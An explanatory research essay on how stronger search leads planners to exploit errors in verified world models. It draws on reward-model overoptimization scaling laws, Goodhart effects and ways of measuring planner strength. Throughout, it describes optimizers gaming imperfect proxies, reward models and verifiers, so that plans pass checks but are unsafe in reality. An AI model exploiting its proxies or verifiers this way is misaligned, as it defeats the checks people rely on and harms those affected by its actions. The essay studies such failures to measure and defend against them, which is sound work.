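# Measuring how often planners exploit verified world models as their search grows stronger

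## Planners, verified world models and the question the curve is meant to answer

A planner is a program that searches for a good sequence of actions. It compares candidates using a world model, which describes how actions change the environment. Engineers write this model by hand or train it on data. Where mistakes would be serious, another program, called a verifier, can check each plan before a machine carries it out. The verifier certifies a plan only if it can show that, according to the world model, the plan meets a stated safety requirement. Anyone who relies on certified plans needs to know how often they are unsafe in reality, and whether this happens more often as planners search harder.

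Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box from one room to the next, and its planner looks for the shortest route. Builders have put up a wall between the rooms, but nobody has added it to the map, so the straight line looks open and far shorter than any detour. The verifier checks this route against the rule that the robot must not touch an obstacle, finds no obstacle on the map and certifies the route. The robot drives into the wall even though every step of the proof was correct. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a similar hypothetical case in which a robot's internal state loses the position of a hidden obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner selects it.

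### What the certificate covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a family of systems that work this way and names it guaranteed safe AI. Such a system has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, including uncertainty about those effects. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This guarantee can be a proof that no violation occurs, or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to Level 10. At Level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is at most the figure it establishes.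 Even a proof that this probability is zero holds only relative to the world model.

People who build working verifiers attach the same condition. *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes a monitor that runs a formal verifier on robot task plans as they are generated and classifies them as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. Its guarantee does not cover omissions in the symbolic model or failures of perception or physical execution. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that a program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if an action's real effect differs from its modeled one.

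The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. A map that omits the wall fails this requirement, so the warehouse robot was never a guaranteed safe system. But this doesn't help the operator much, because nothing in the certificate shows whether the requirement holds.

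A better answer is to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers the plan for T steps, then the plan should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. For instance, ε = 0.001 and T = 50 give about 95%, so at most 5% of such plans should fail. But an ε estimated on ordinary routes may not hold on the routes a planner picks, because an error such as a wall missing from the model makes the planner more likely to pick the affected route.

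### Why search finds the errors

A plan chosen at random is unlikely to run into a rare error in the world model. Suppose that one route in a thousand runs through the wall missing from the model, that the model gives these routes better scores than any others, and that the verifier accepts every route. A robot that follows random routes will crash, on average, once in a thousand trips.

A planner using best-of-n, the simplest form of search, draws n plans from a starting distribution (the base plan distribution), scores each in the world model and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. The robot then crashes whenever at least one of the n routes crosses the wall, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n, or about 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. The map is the same as before, but the planner scores more routes, and its selection rule favours the ones the map gets wrong.

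Two older ideas describe this. One is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here the measure is predicted cost, which may track real cost well for ordinary plans but badly for plans the planner selected for their low predicted cost. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the law as a problem for safety specifications that rely on proxies, especially under strong planning. It applies to the world model too, because predicted cost is a proxy for real cost.

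The statistical version is the optimizer's curse: the best of many noisy estimates is, on average, an overestimate. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to planners by treating a plan's predicted cost as its real cost plus an error. When N candidates have similar real costs and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the real cost of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost exceeds the prediction by about σ√(2 ln N). This gap grows slowly, from about 3.4σ with 300 candidates to 4.3σ with 9,000. A missing wall, however, produces a rare and very large error rather than Gaussian noise, and in the warehouse illustration the planner almost always chooses a plan that exploits it once n passes a few thousand. How fast exploitation grows with search therefore depends on the distribution of errors, which is a reason to measure it. The formula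 also assumes a fixed set of candidates, whereas most planners adapt theirs as they search, so Jia and colleagues treat it as a prediction about planners that still needs testing.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models of the same environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite order. For problems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that a model is exploitable on the set of all stationary policies if it orders them differently from reality in any way and does not value them all equally. This remains true when only near-optimal policies are considered. The paper also shows that large reversals cannot occur when the planning horizon is short enough for the model's error, but it measures that error at the single worst state and action. A map that shows free passage where there is a wall has the maximum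 error of 1 at that spot, so the theorem guarantees little for planning more than one step ahead.

The theorem does not establish whether a planner of a given strength will find a reversed pair, or whether the policy it then prefers is dangerous or only a little slower.

### How planners search harder

Best-of-n draws all its plans from the same distribution, so it needs an enormous number of draws to find very unusual plans. Planners commonly used with learned world models improve their distribution during the search. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples a batch of action sequences, scores them in the world model, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, refits the sampling distribution to those and repeats. In the standard setup that Jia and colleagues examined, CEM samples 300 sequences per round, refits to the best 10 and runs for 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 sequences to produce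 one plan. It then executes the mean of the final distribution.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is similar, but its selection is softer. It samples perturbed versions of the current plan and averages them all, with weights that fall exponentially as predicted cost rises. Both methods start each round from the result of the previous one, so they can reach plans that best-of-n would almost never draw, including plans deep inside a region where the model is wrong.

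The number of scored plans is one measure of planner strength. Another is KL distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the planner away from the base plan distribution. For each plan that the planner might choose, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the planner makes it than the base distribution did; the KL distance is the average of these logarithms over the planner's choices. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the warehouse illustration then looks like this:

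| Routes drawn (n) | KL distance (nats) | Chance that the chosen route hits the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% |

### The curve and its flat stretches

The table is a made-up example of the curve that a tester would like to measure. It is based on a language-model experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They selected answers using an imperfect learned score, then judged them with a separate "gold" score that stood in for human opinion. As KL distance grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, and they fitted short formulas to this pattern. They call the harmful part overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy so far that the true objective suffers.

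The proposal for verified world models keeps planner strength on the horizontal axis and puts the exploitation rate on the vertical axis. The exploitation rate is the share of the planner's certified plans that turn out to be unsafe in the ground truth. The ground truth is a trusted simulator or the real system, and the planner never sees it. To get one point, a tester fixes the world model, the verifier and the tasks, runs the planner at one strength on every task, sets aside the plans that the verifier rejects, executes the rest in the ground truth and counts the unsafe ones. The tester then repeats the process with more search to get the next point.

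A rising curve means that stronger planners exploit the model more, but a flat curve is much harder to interpret. Suppose the rate climbs to 2% and stays there while the search budget grows a hundredfold. The reassuring explanation is that the certificate rests on a sound bound. If the verifier passes only plans whose true probability of an unsafe outcome is at most 2%, and its assumptions hold for every plan within its scope, then no amount of search can push the expected rate above 2%.

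But the search may have been too weak. In the warehouse example, a tester who compares n = 1 with n = 10 on a hundred tasks each will usually see no more than one crash at either setting, and could easily report a flat line near zero. Real planners also stall, even with large search budgets. Jia and colleagues examined CEM's failures on tasks in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block into position. In 29 of 34 failures with one world model, the model's cost function assigned a lower cost to a known solution than to any sequence CEM had scored. A search that misses good plans with low predicted costs can presumably miss dangerous ones with low predicted costs too, and a better planner might later find them.

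The testbed, meaning the tasks and model flaws on which the tester measures the curve, may also contain too little for the planner to exploit. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM on DINO-WM, a learned world model, and executed its plan after every round of search. They counted the problems that the plan from some round solved but the final plan failed. This measure has a different denominator from the exploitation rate, and its failures are missed goals, with no certificate involved. On Wall, a task where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, CEM lost 52% of the problems it had solved. On two other tasks with DINO-WM it lost none. Someone who tested only those two would have seen a flat line and missed the failures on Wall, where the released training data contained wrong position labels for the planner to exploit.

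These explanations can look identical on the plot, but they call for very different decisions. Only a sound bound gives any reason to expect the line to stay flat with a stronger planner.

### What experiments have covered so far

The measurements to date come from learned world models without proofs. The clearest example is the Wall task, where success peaks at 0.56 after 11 rounds of CEM and falls to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost of the plan keeps falling. This effect depends on the model and the task. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, Tian and colleagues found seven in which the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the search had solved, and six in which it failed on at most 8%. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports a case where a wider search instead raised success, with the score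 unchanged.

All of this falls short of guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models as well as verifiers, and they place trained black-box simulators, a category that fairly describes DINO-WM, at Level 1 of 5. Models that are both learned and open to formal analysis are still largely a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents them as a vision, with some evidence that the components are feasible. Proponents and critics of guaranteed safe AI disagree about how far the idea can go. Even for learned models, Wang and colleagues note that few experiments among the works they cite measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans selected using that confidence. No published study appears to have fitted an exploitation curve for a formally verified world model.

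The learned-model numbers can't fill that gap, because it isn't clear whether a verifier raises or lowers the rate. A verifier rejects plans that the model predicts to be unsafe, some of which would have caused real accidents. But it can't reject a route through a wall that is missing from the model. If the rejected plans were mostly real shortcuts past obstacles on the map, then a larger share of the remaining efficient-looking plans will look efficient only because the map is wrong.

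## The overoptimization curves measured on reward models

Developers often begin training a language model to give answers people like by training a reward model. The reward model scores answers to a prompt, and it is trained to give a higher score to whichever of two answers a person preferred. The score is a proxy for human judgment, and selecting too hard for it leads to overoptimization. Researchers had often noticed this effect, but Gao and colleagues point out that nobody had measured it carefully, because plotting a curve requires many expensive human judgments.

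### A large reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the humans with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, defined its scores as the truth, and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of these synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

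In the main experiments, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated the answers. This model, the initial policy, corresponds to the base plan distribution. The researchers optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's parameters in small steps so that answers with high proxy scores become more likely. Neither procedure used the gold scores to choose answers. The researchers shifted all scores so that the initial policy averages 0 and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold score of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

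Measuring the best-of-n curve takes little compute, because one pool of answers can be reused for every n. If a pool of N answers is sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, answer i has the highest score in a random draw of n answers when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. This happens with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives an unbiased estimate of the expected gold score for every n up to N, with less noise than repeated random draws. A tester could do the same with a pool of scored plans.

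### Two formulas and their peaks

KL distance behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. If R(d) is the average gold score at distance d, their fits are:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the optimizer and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, αd is the gain that selection would bring without overoptimization, and βd² is the loss from overoptimization.

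The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the height is α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. (One plot caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is βd. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

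The following table is an illustration with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, put into the best-of-n formula:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The score peaks early, at about 147 draws, and then declines slowly. At n = 1,000 it has fallen by only 5%, which someone who stopped there might well attribute to noise. The same coefficients in the reinforcement-learning formula would put the peak at d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats, with a height of 5. Coefficients from one optimizer therefore can't be used for the other, and the KL distance at which one starts to do harm doesn't predict where the other will.

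### The prediction at n = 60,000

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying several on their own data, and a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many hump-shaped curves. The best-of-n formula is more persuasive than an ordinary curve fit because they chose its form before collecting some of the data it predicted. They had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, when they chose it, and it predicted the new part of the curve well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning formula from low KL distances to higher ones, but they claim a true advance prediction only for best-of-n.

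Taking sixty times as many samples increases d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The extrapolation was still a real test, because the score on the illustrative curve above loses another 30% over that range, so a formula that levelled off at n = 1,000 would have failed visibly. The prediction offers much less support for the formula at much larger d. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples, which is too many for anyone to check the formula there.

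The smooth curve is also an average over many prompts, and on a single prompt the gold score can jump up and down as the proxy score rises. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". A 12-million-parameter proxy scores "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, and its gold score is 0.48. The proxy's top answer among 100 is about a tornado (gold score −0.34), and its top answer among 30,000 is about a pothole (0.55). The gold model thus scores the pothole answer above "A sponge", the correct answer. Errors of this kind don't show up on the curves, because the experiment counts the gold model as correct by definition. The paper lists the gap between the gold labels and what people actually want as its main limitation.

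### What changes the coefficients

The paper's title refers to scaling laws because α and β change smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For both optimizers, β falls as the proxy grows, so larger proxies withstand more optimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α fixed across all proxy sizes and vary only β. These trends let them predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

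A small error in estimating β can cause a large error in the location of the peak, where optimization should stop. In the illustration, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 2 to d = 2.5, which raises the best n from 147 to about 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the same change moves the peak from d ≈ 20 to d ≈ 55, because the peak distance grows exponentially with α/β.

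More training data for the proxy also helped, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons left it unchanged.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence that a more capable planner will exploit its model no more than a weaker one, since Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and say that they may have missed a trend.

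They also added a penalty on KL distance to the reinforcement-learning objective. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Noise, or answers unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues explain the two terms using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. They connect α with regressional Goodhart, the optimizer's curse for a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, equal to the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. For example, if the noise variance is half the gold variance, the expected gold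 gain is two thirds of the proxy gain.

Noise of this kind slows the gain but never reverses it, and leaves it nearly linear in d. The expected best of n normally distributed scores is 1.54 standard deviations above average at n = 10 and 3.24 at n = 1,000. Dividing by d gives 1.30 and 1.33, so the score, like any fixed fraction of it, is almost proportional to d. This accounts for the αd term, but the downturn must have another cause.

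The authors expect that cause to be mostly extremal Goodhart. Further optimization reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and on these the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then makes answers longer than is useful. On this reading, a smaller β means that the proxy is more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

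This reading is plausible, but the fits don't establish it. Their own argument also allows for another explanation, independent noise with a different distribution. In a synthetic best-of-n experiment, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) draws a true value and an error independently, adds them to get the proxy score, and selects the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. The true value of the selected sample keeps rising with n when the error is normal, but never rises significantly above zero when the error follows the Lévy distribution, whose extremes are so large that its variance is infinite. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain this failure, because every sample comes from the same distribution.

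Both mechanisms have counterparts in a world model. A learned model may fail in states absent from its training data, and a map may omit a wall on an ordinary route. Either error could bend a curve downward, and a tester could not tell from the fitted value of β which one was responsible.

### Where the fits failed

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A straight line in d looked about right for best-of-n but fitted poorly, because the measured scores bend slightly downward. The gold-score formulas with a smaller β gave predictions that were consistently too low at large KL distances. The lack of a formula matters because the proxy score is the only one an operator sees in practice. It also weakens the explanation of α, which compares the gold score's slope with the proxy score's.

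*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits a normal curve to the upper tail of a small sample of proxy scores, then estimates the highest score expected from a much larger sample. Its evidence for the normal tail includes sets of 5,000 reward-model scores for partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. If scores were normal, the expected best score would rise almost linearly with d. The downward bend in the older data therefore suggests a thinner tail, and this method would probably overestimate the best scores on those proxies. The method also predicts only the proxy score and doesn't show where true quality begins to fall.

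The reinforcement-learning formula also breaks down near the origin, because its slope, the predicted rate of improvement, grows without limit as d approaches 0. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested d(α − β log(1 + d)), which has a finite slope at the origin but extrapolated substantially worse. It also tested d(α − βd^γ), which adds a third constant. The best fits had small values of γ, where the curve closely resembles the logarithmic one because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ shrinks. The paper kept the logarithm because it fitted and extrapolated best, and had no theory that required it. Curves for weak planners lie close to the origin, where the formula is least reliable.

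### The same formula fitted to win rates

An exploitation rate lies between 0 and 1, unlike a reward score, so it matters whether these formulas can describe a bounded quantity. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tried the reinforcement-learning formula on a win rate instead of the gold score. They studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Their models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and summarized Reddit posts. The win rate was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

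The researchers trained each model with three methods and seven strengths of the KL penalty. The win rate generally rose and then fell as KL distance grew. The formula fitted these points with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the formula. The comparison therefore supports using the square root of KL distance but does little to settle whether the logarithm is needed. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. Noise of that size can easily hide the difference between two similar curves.

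Nothing in either formula keeps its prediction between 0 and 1, so these fits hold only over the range that the experiment covered.

Model size had a much stronger effect here than policy size did in the earlier experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it and, with one of the three methods, showed little or no decline. In DPO and its relatives, the trained model also serves as an implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger proxy. The result fits the earlier finding that larger proxies withstand more optimization.

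### Replications and revisions since 2025

Researchers have since applied the gold-and-proxy design to openly available models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 70 and 160 million, and a policy with 410 million. It studies the effect of retraining the reward model between rounds of optimization. Gao and colleagues had predicted that if k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the gold score will be βd log k higher than after a single round covering d. They expected this to fail for large k, because each round becomes too short for their formula to apply.

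The hump depends on the optimizer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares three algorithms against the same proxy. Overoptimization set in early under PPO and one other algorithm, and the paper attributes this to a less accurate proxy trained on a smaller dataset. The proxy and gold scores both rose throughout training under BSPO, the paper's own regularized method. The KL penalty did worse in the 2022 experiments, where it did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

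An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a hump either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but preserves the ranking, so best-of-n never does harm. The paper also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which derives conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement, as well as the familiar rise and fall.

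The claim that policy size hardly matters now looks less secure. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models on the verdicts of judges that compare two stories in words. Some of these judges reason before they answer, and others give only a verdict. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the two smallest policies, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, reached their best gold rating near the end of about 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With verdict-only judges, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The 2022 finding isn't exactly comparable, because it concerned the KL distance at the peak rather than the number of training steps. A large policy could cover the same distance in fewer steps, although in the 2022 runs the larger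 policy covered less distance.

The same experiments undercut a suggestion Gao and colleagues made in 2022, on weak evidence, that proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, yet verdict-only judges trained policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The gold model is itself a verdict-only judge and may favour policies trained with similar judges. When a different model compared the best outputs, it preferred those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Still, agreement on a fixed set and results under optimization clearly can rank judges differently, which is another reason not to infer a world model's exploitation rate from its accuracy on ordinary plans.

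These experiments don't provide a new test of the formulas. The researchers can't fully reconstruct how their surviving KL values were smoothed and otherwise processed, and some of the values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL distance. They therefore decline to draw a quantitative curve from these values.

The most substantial revision concerns training data, where the 2022 trends were least clean. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an upper limit on the gain in gold score, given the KL budget K and the number of comparisons M. It assumes that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that the initial policy chooses answers without regard to these scores. A standard entropy inequality then limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the smallest of these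 limits is σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The argument explains why gold scores first rise with the square root of KL distance, but not why they later fall. In the construction showing that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so a larger KL budget never lowers the expected gold score. The gain levels off once the information in the data is exhausted. For the expected gold score to fall, the proxy must be a worse estimate than the data allow.

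Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain over best-of-n runs with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain and a line in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better, though the square root fits better for the larger proxies. On the square-root fit, the gain grows slowly with M, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Because they fitted only the highest gain in each run, their result doesn't test the shape of the decline that follows.

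No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have refitted the two original formulas to new measurements of gold score against KL distance. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is still mainly the GPT-3 experiments and their one advance prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula is also supported by the win-rate fits, although a quadratic in d fit those data equally well. Neither formula is established as a general law, so a tester who uses one for a planner would need to compare it with simpler curves and then check its predictions at search budgets left out of the fit.

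## Search budget, KL distance and compute as measures of planner strength

The reward-model curves have KL distance on the horizontal axis. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues approximated this distance with a formula that uses only n, and for reinforcement learning they could estimate it from the language model's probabilities. Planners that search a world model rarely provide such probabilities, so a tester may have to measure the number of plans they score or the compute they use instead. These measures can rank the same two planners differently, and the shape of an exploitation curve depends on which measure the tester uses.

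### Counting the plans a planner scores

A search budget is the number of candidate plans a planner scores before choosing one. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the candidates over all rounds of search, so CEM with N candidates in each of K rounds has a budget of NK.

Other papers count calls to the predictor, the part of a learned world model that works out the next state. Each call advances one candidate plan by one step, so CEM makes candidates × horizon × rounds calls, where the horizon is the number of steps in a plan (*Manufacturing Differential Sparsity*, 2026). *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) uses 300 candidates, 30 rounds and a horizon of 5, so one search scores 9,000 plans and makes 45,000 predictor calls. Doubling the horizon doubles the calls without increasing the number of plans scored. Tree search builds plans piece by piece, so its natural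 unit is the node, a partial plan that the planner has scored. A robot that replans as it moves runs many searches per task, so a tester has to state whether the budget covers one search or one task.

None of these counts reflects how the planner picks its candidates. The software platform *stable-worldmodel* (2026) includes a planner called predictive sampling, which makes N − 1 noisy copies of a starting plan, scores them together with the original, and returns the one that scores best. This is essentially best-of-n. CEM behaves differently on the same budget because every round after the first samples near the best plans found so far.

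CEM can reach a much lower predicted cost than best-of-n with the same number of scored plans. Suppose a plan consists of ten numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its predicted cost is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and 1. The average cost of a random plan is 20, and the best of 9,000 random plans has a cost of about 2. By a rough calculation, CEM with 300 candidates per round, refitted to the best 30, closes 40% to 50% of the remaining distance to the ideal plan in each early round, and the cost of its mean plan falls below 0.1 within ten rounds, after at most 3,000 scores. Best-of-n would need about 57 billion draws to expect a cost that low.

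CEM can also be weaker than independent sampling. Suppose the predicted cost depends on a single normally distributed number and keeps falling as that number rises. The best of 9,000 independent draws lies about 3.8 standard deviations above the average. CEM stalls at about 3.0 because each refit shrinks the spread of its samples to about 41% of its previous value. About one random plan in 700 beats that level. So 9,000 evaluations by CEM may be equivalent to billions of independent draws or fewer than a thousand, depending on the shape of the cost function.

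Implementations also differ in ways that the budget doesn't show. The CEM planner in *LeWorldModel* (2026) executes the mean of its final distribution, which it may never have scored, while the one in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) executes the best-scoring sequence it found. *Rethinking Actions* (2026) uses the usual 9,000 scores per search, but starts from a continuation of the robot's motion rather than from zero. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), each search after the first starts from the previous solution, shifted forward by one step, so a search of only three rounds builds on earlier searches.

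Even with independent draws, n alone doesn't determine the strength of selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a sampler that picks among n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is a temperature. When λ is near zero, this is effectively ordinary best-of-n, but when λ is very high, the sampler picks almost uniformly, so selection is hardly stronger with n = 10,000 than with n = 1.

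A planner may also do much of its searching before run time. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) includes a baseline trained for 1,000 rounds of policy improvement inside a frozen world model. This training gives the baseline many chances to learn the model's errors, but a count of the plans it scores at run time leaves the training out.

Other planners adjust the length of their search as they run. *When to Refine* (Huang, 2026) describes a learned rule that stops CEM after five rounds or lets it run for ten more. With this rule, CEM scored 23.81% fewer plans than a fixed 15-round search and succeeded in 25 of 32 trials, compared with 28 for the fixed search. Such a planner's budget depends partly on the task's difficulty, so testers should plot results against the setting they control and report the average number of plans scored at each setting.

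### KL distance for best-of-n

The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n comes from a short derivation. Give each plan a rank u, the share of base plans with a lower predicted score. If scores are continuous, ties have probability zero, and the rank of a random base plan is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do. This happens with probability uⁿ, so the chosen plan's rank has density n·u^(n−1). Selection depends only on the score, so this density is also the factor by which best-of-n makes a plan of rank u likelier than it was under the base distribution. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen plans:

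KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

The last integral equals −1/n, which gives the formula. The result is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, 8.1 for n = 9,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 nats, which is why OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

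*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL distance, although many papers treat it as always exact. The paper's simplest counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. For large n, best-of-n nearly always returns the better outcome, which makes that outcome about twice as likely as before. The true KL distance therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit as n increases.

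The error is small when n draws are unlikely to include the same plan twice. It is at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the squared base probabilities, and that sum is the chance that two given draws are the same plan. The formula gives much too high a value when n times the base probability of the chosen plan is well above 1. If the warehouse robot has 1,000 equally likely routes, its KL distance can't exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but the formula gives 8.2 at n = 10,000. Tied scores have a similar effect, for instance when plans are scored by a predicted whole number of steps. The formula is exact for a planner that samples from a continuous distribution and scores plans on a continuous scale.

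For finite sets of plans, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator. Let ε be the base probability of the chosen plan and s = (1 − ε)ⁿ the probability that n draws all miss it. The estimate is:

s·[ln n + (n − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/ε)

A tester averages the estimate over repeated runs. The estimate never exceeds the formula. It stays close to the formula when nε is small and approaches ln(1/ε) when nε is large, so for the robot with 1,000 routes it gives the correct 6.9 nats at n = 10,000. Beirami and colleagues also conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true KL distance. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests.

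One of their examples, which resembles a rare flaw in a world model, has five possible outcomes. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The true KL distance levels off near ln 4, or 1.4 nats, then climbs towards 9.2 once n is large enough for the search to find the rare outcome. Between n = 20 and n = 100, the true distance barely changes, but the formula's estimate rises from 2.0 to 3.6 nats. A tester who relied on the formula would think the planner had become much stronger over that range.

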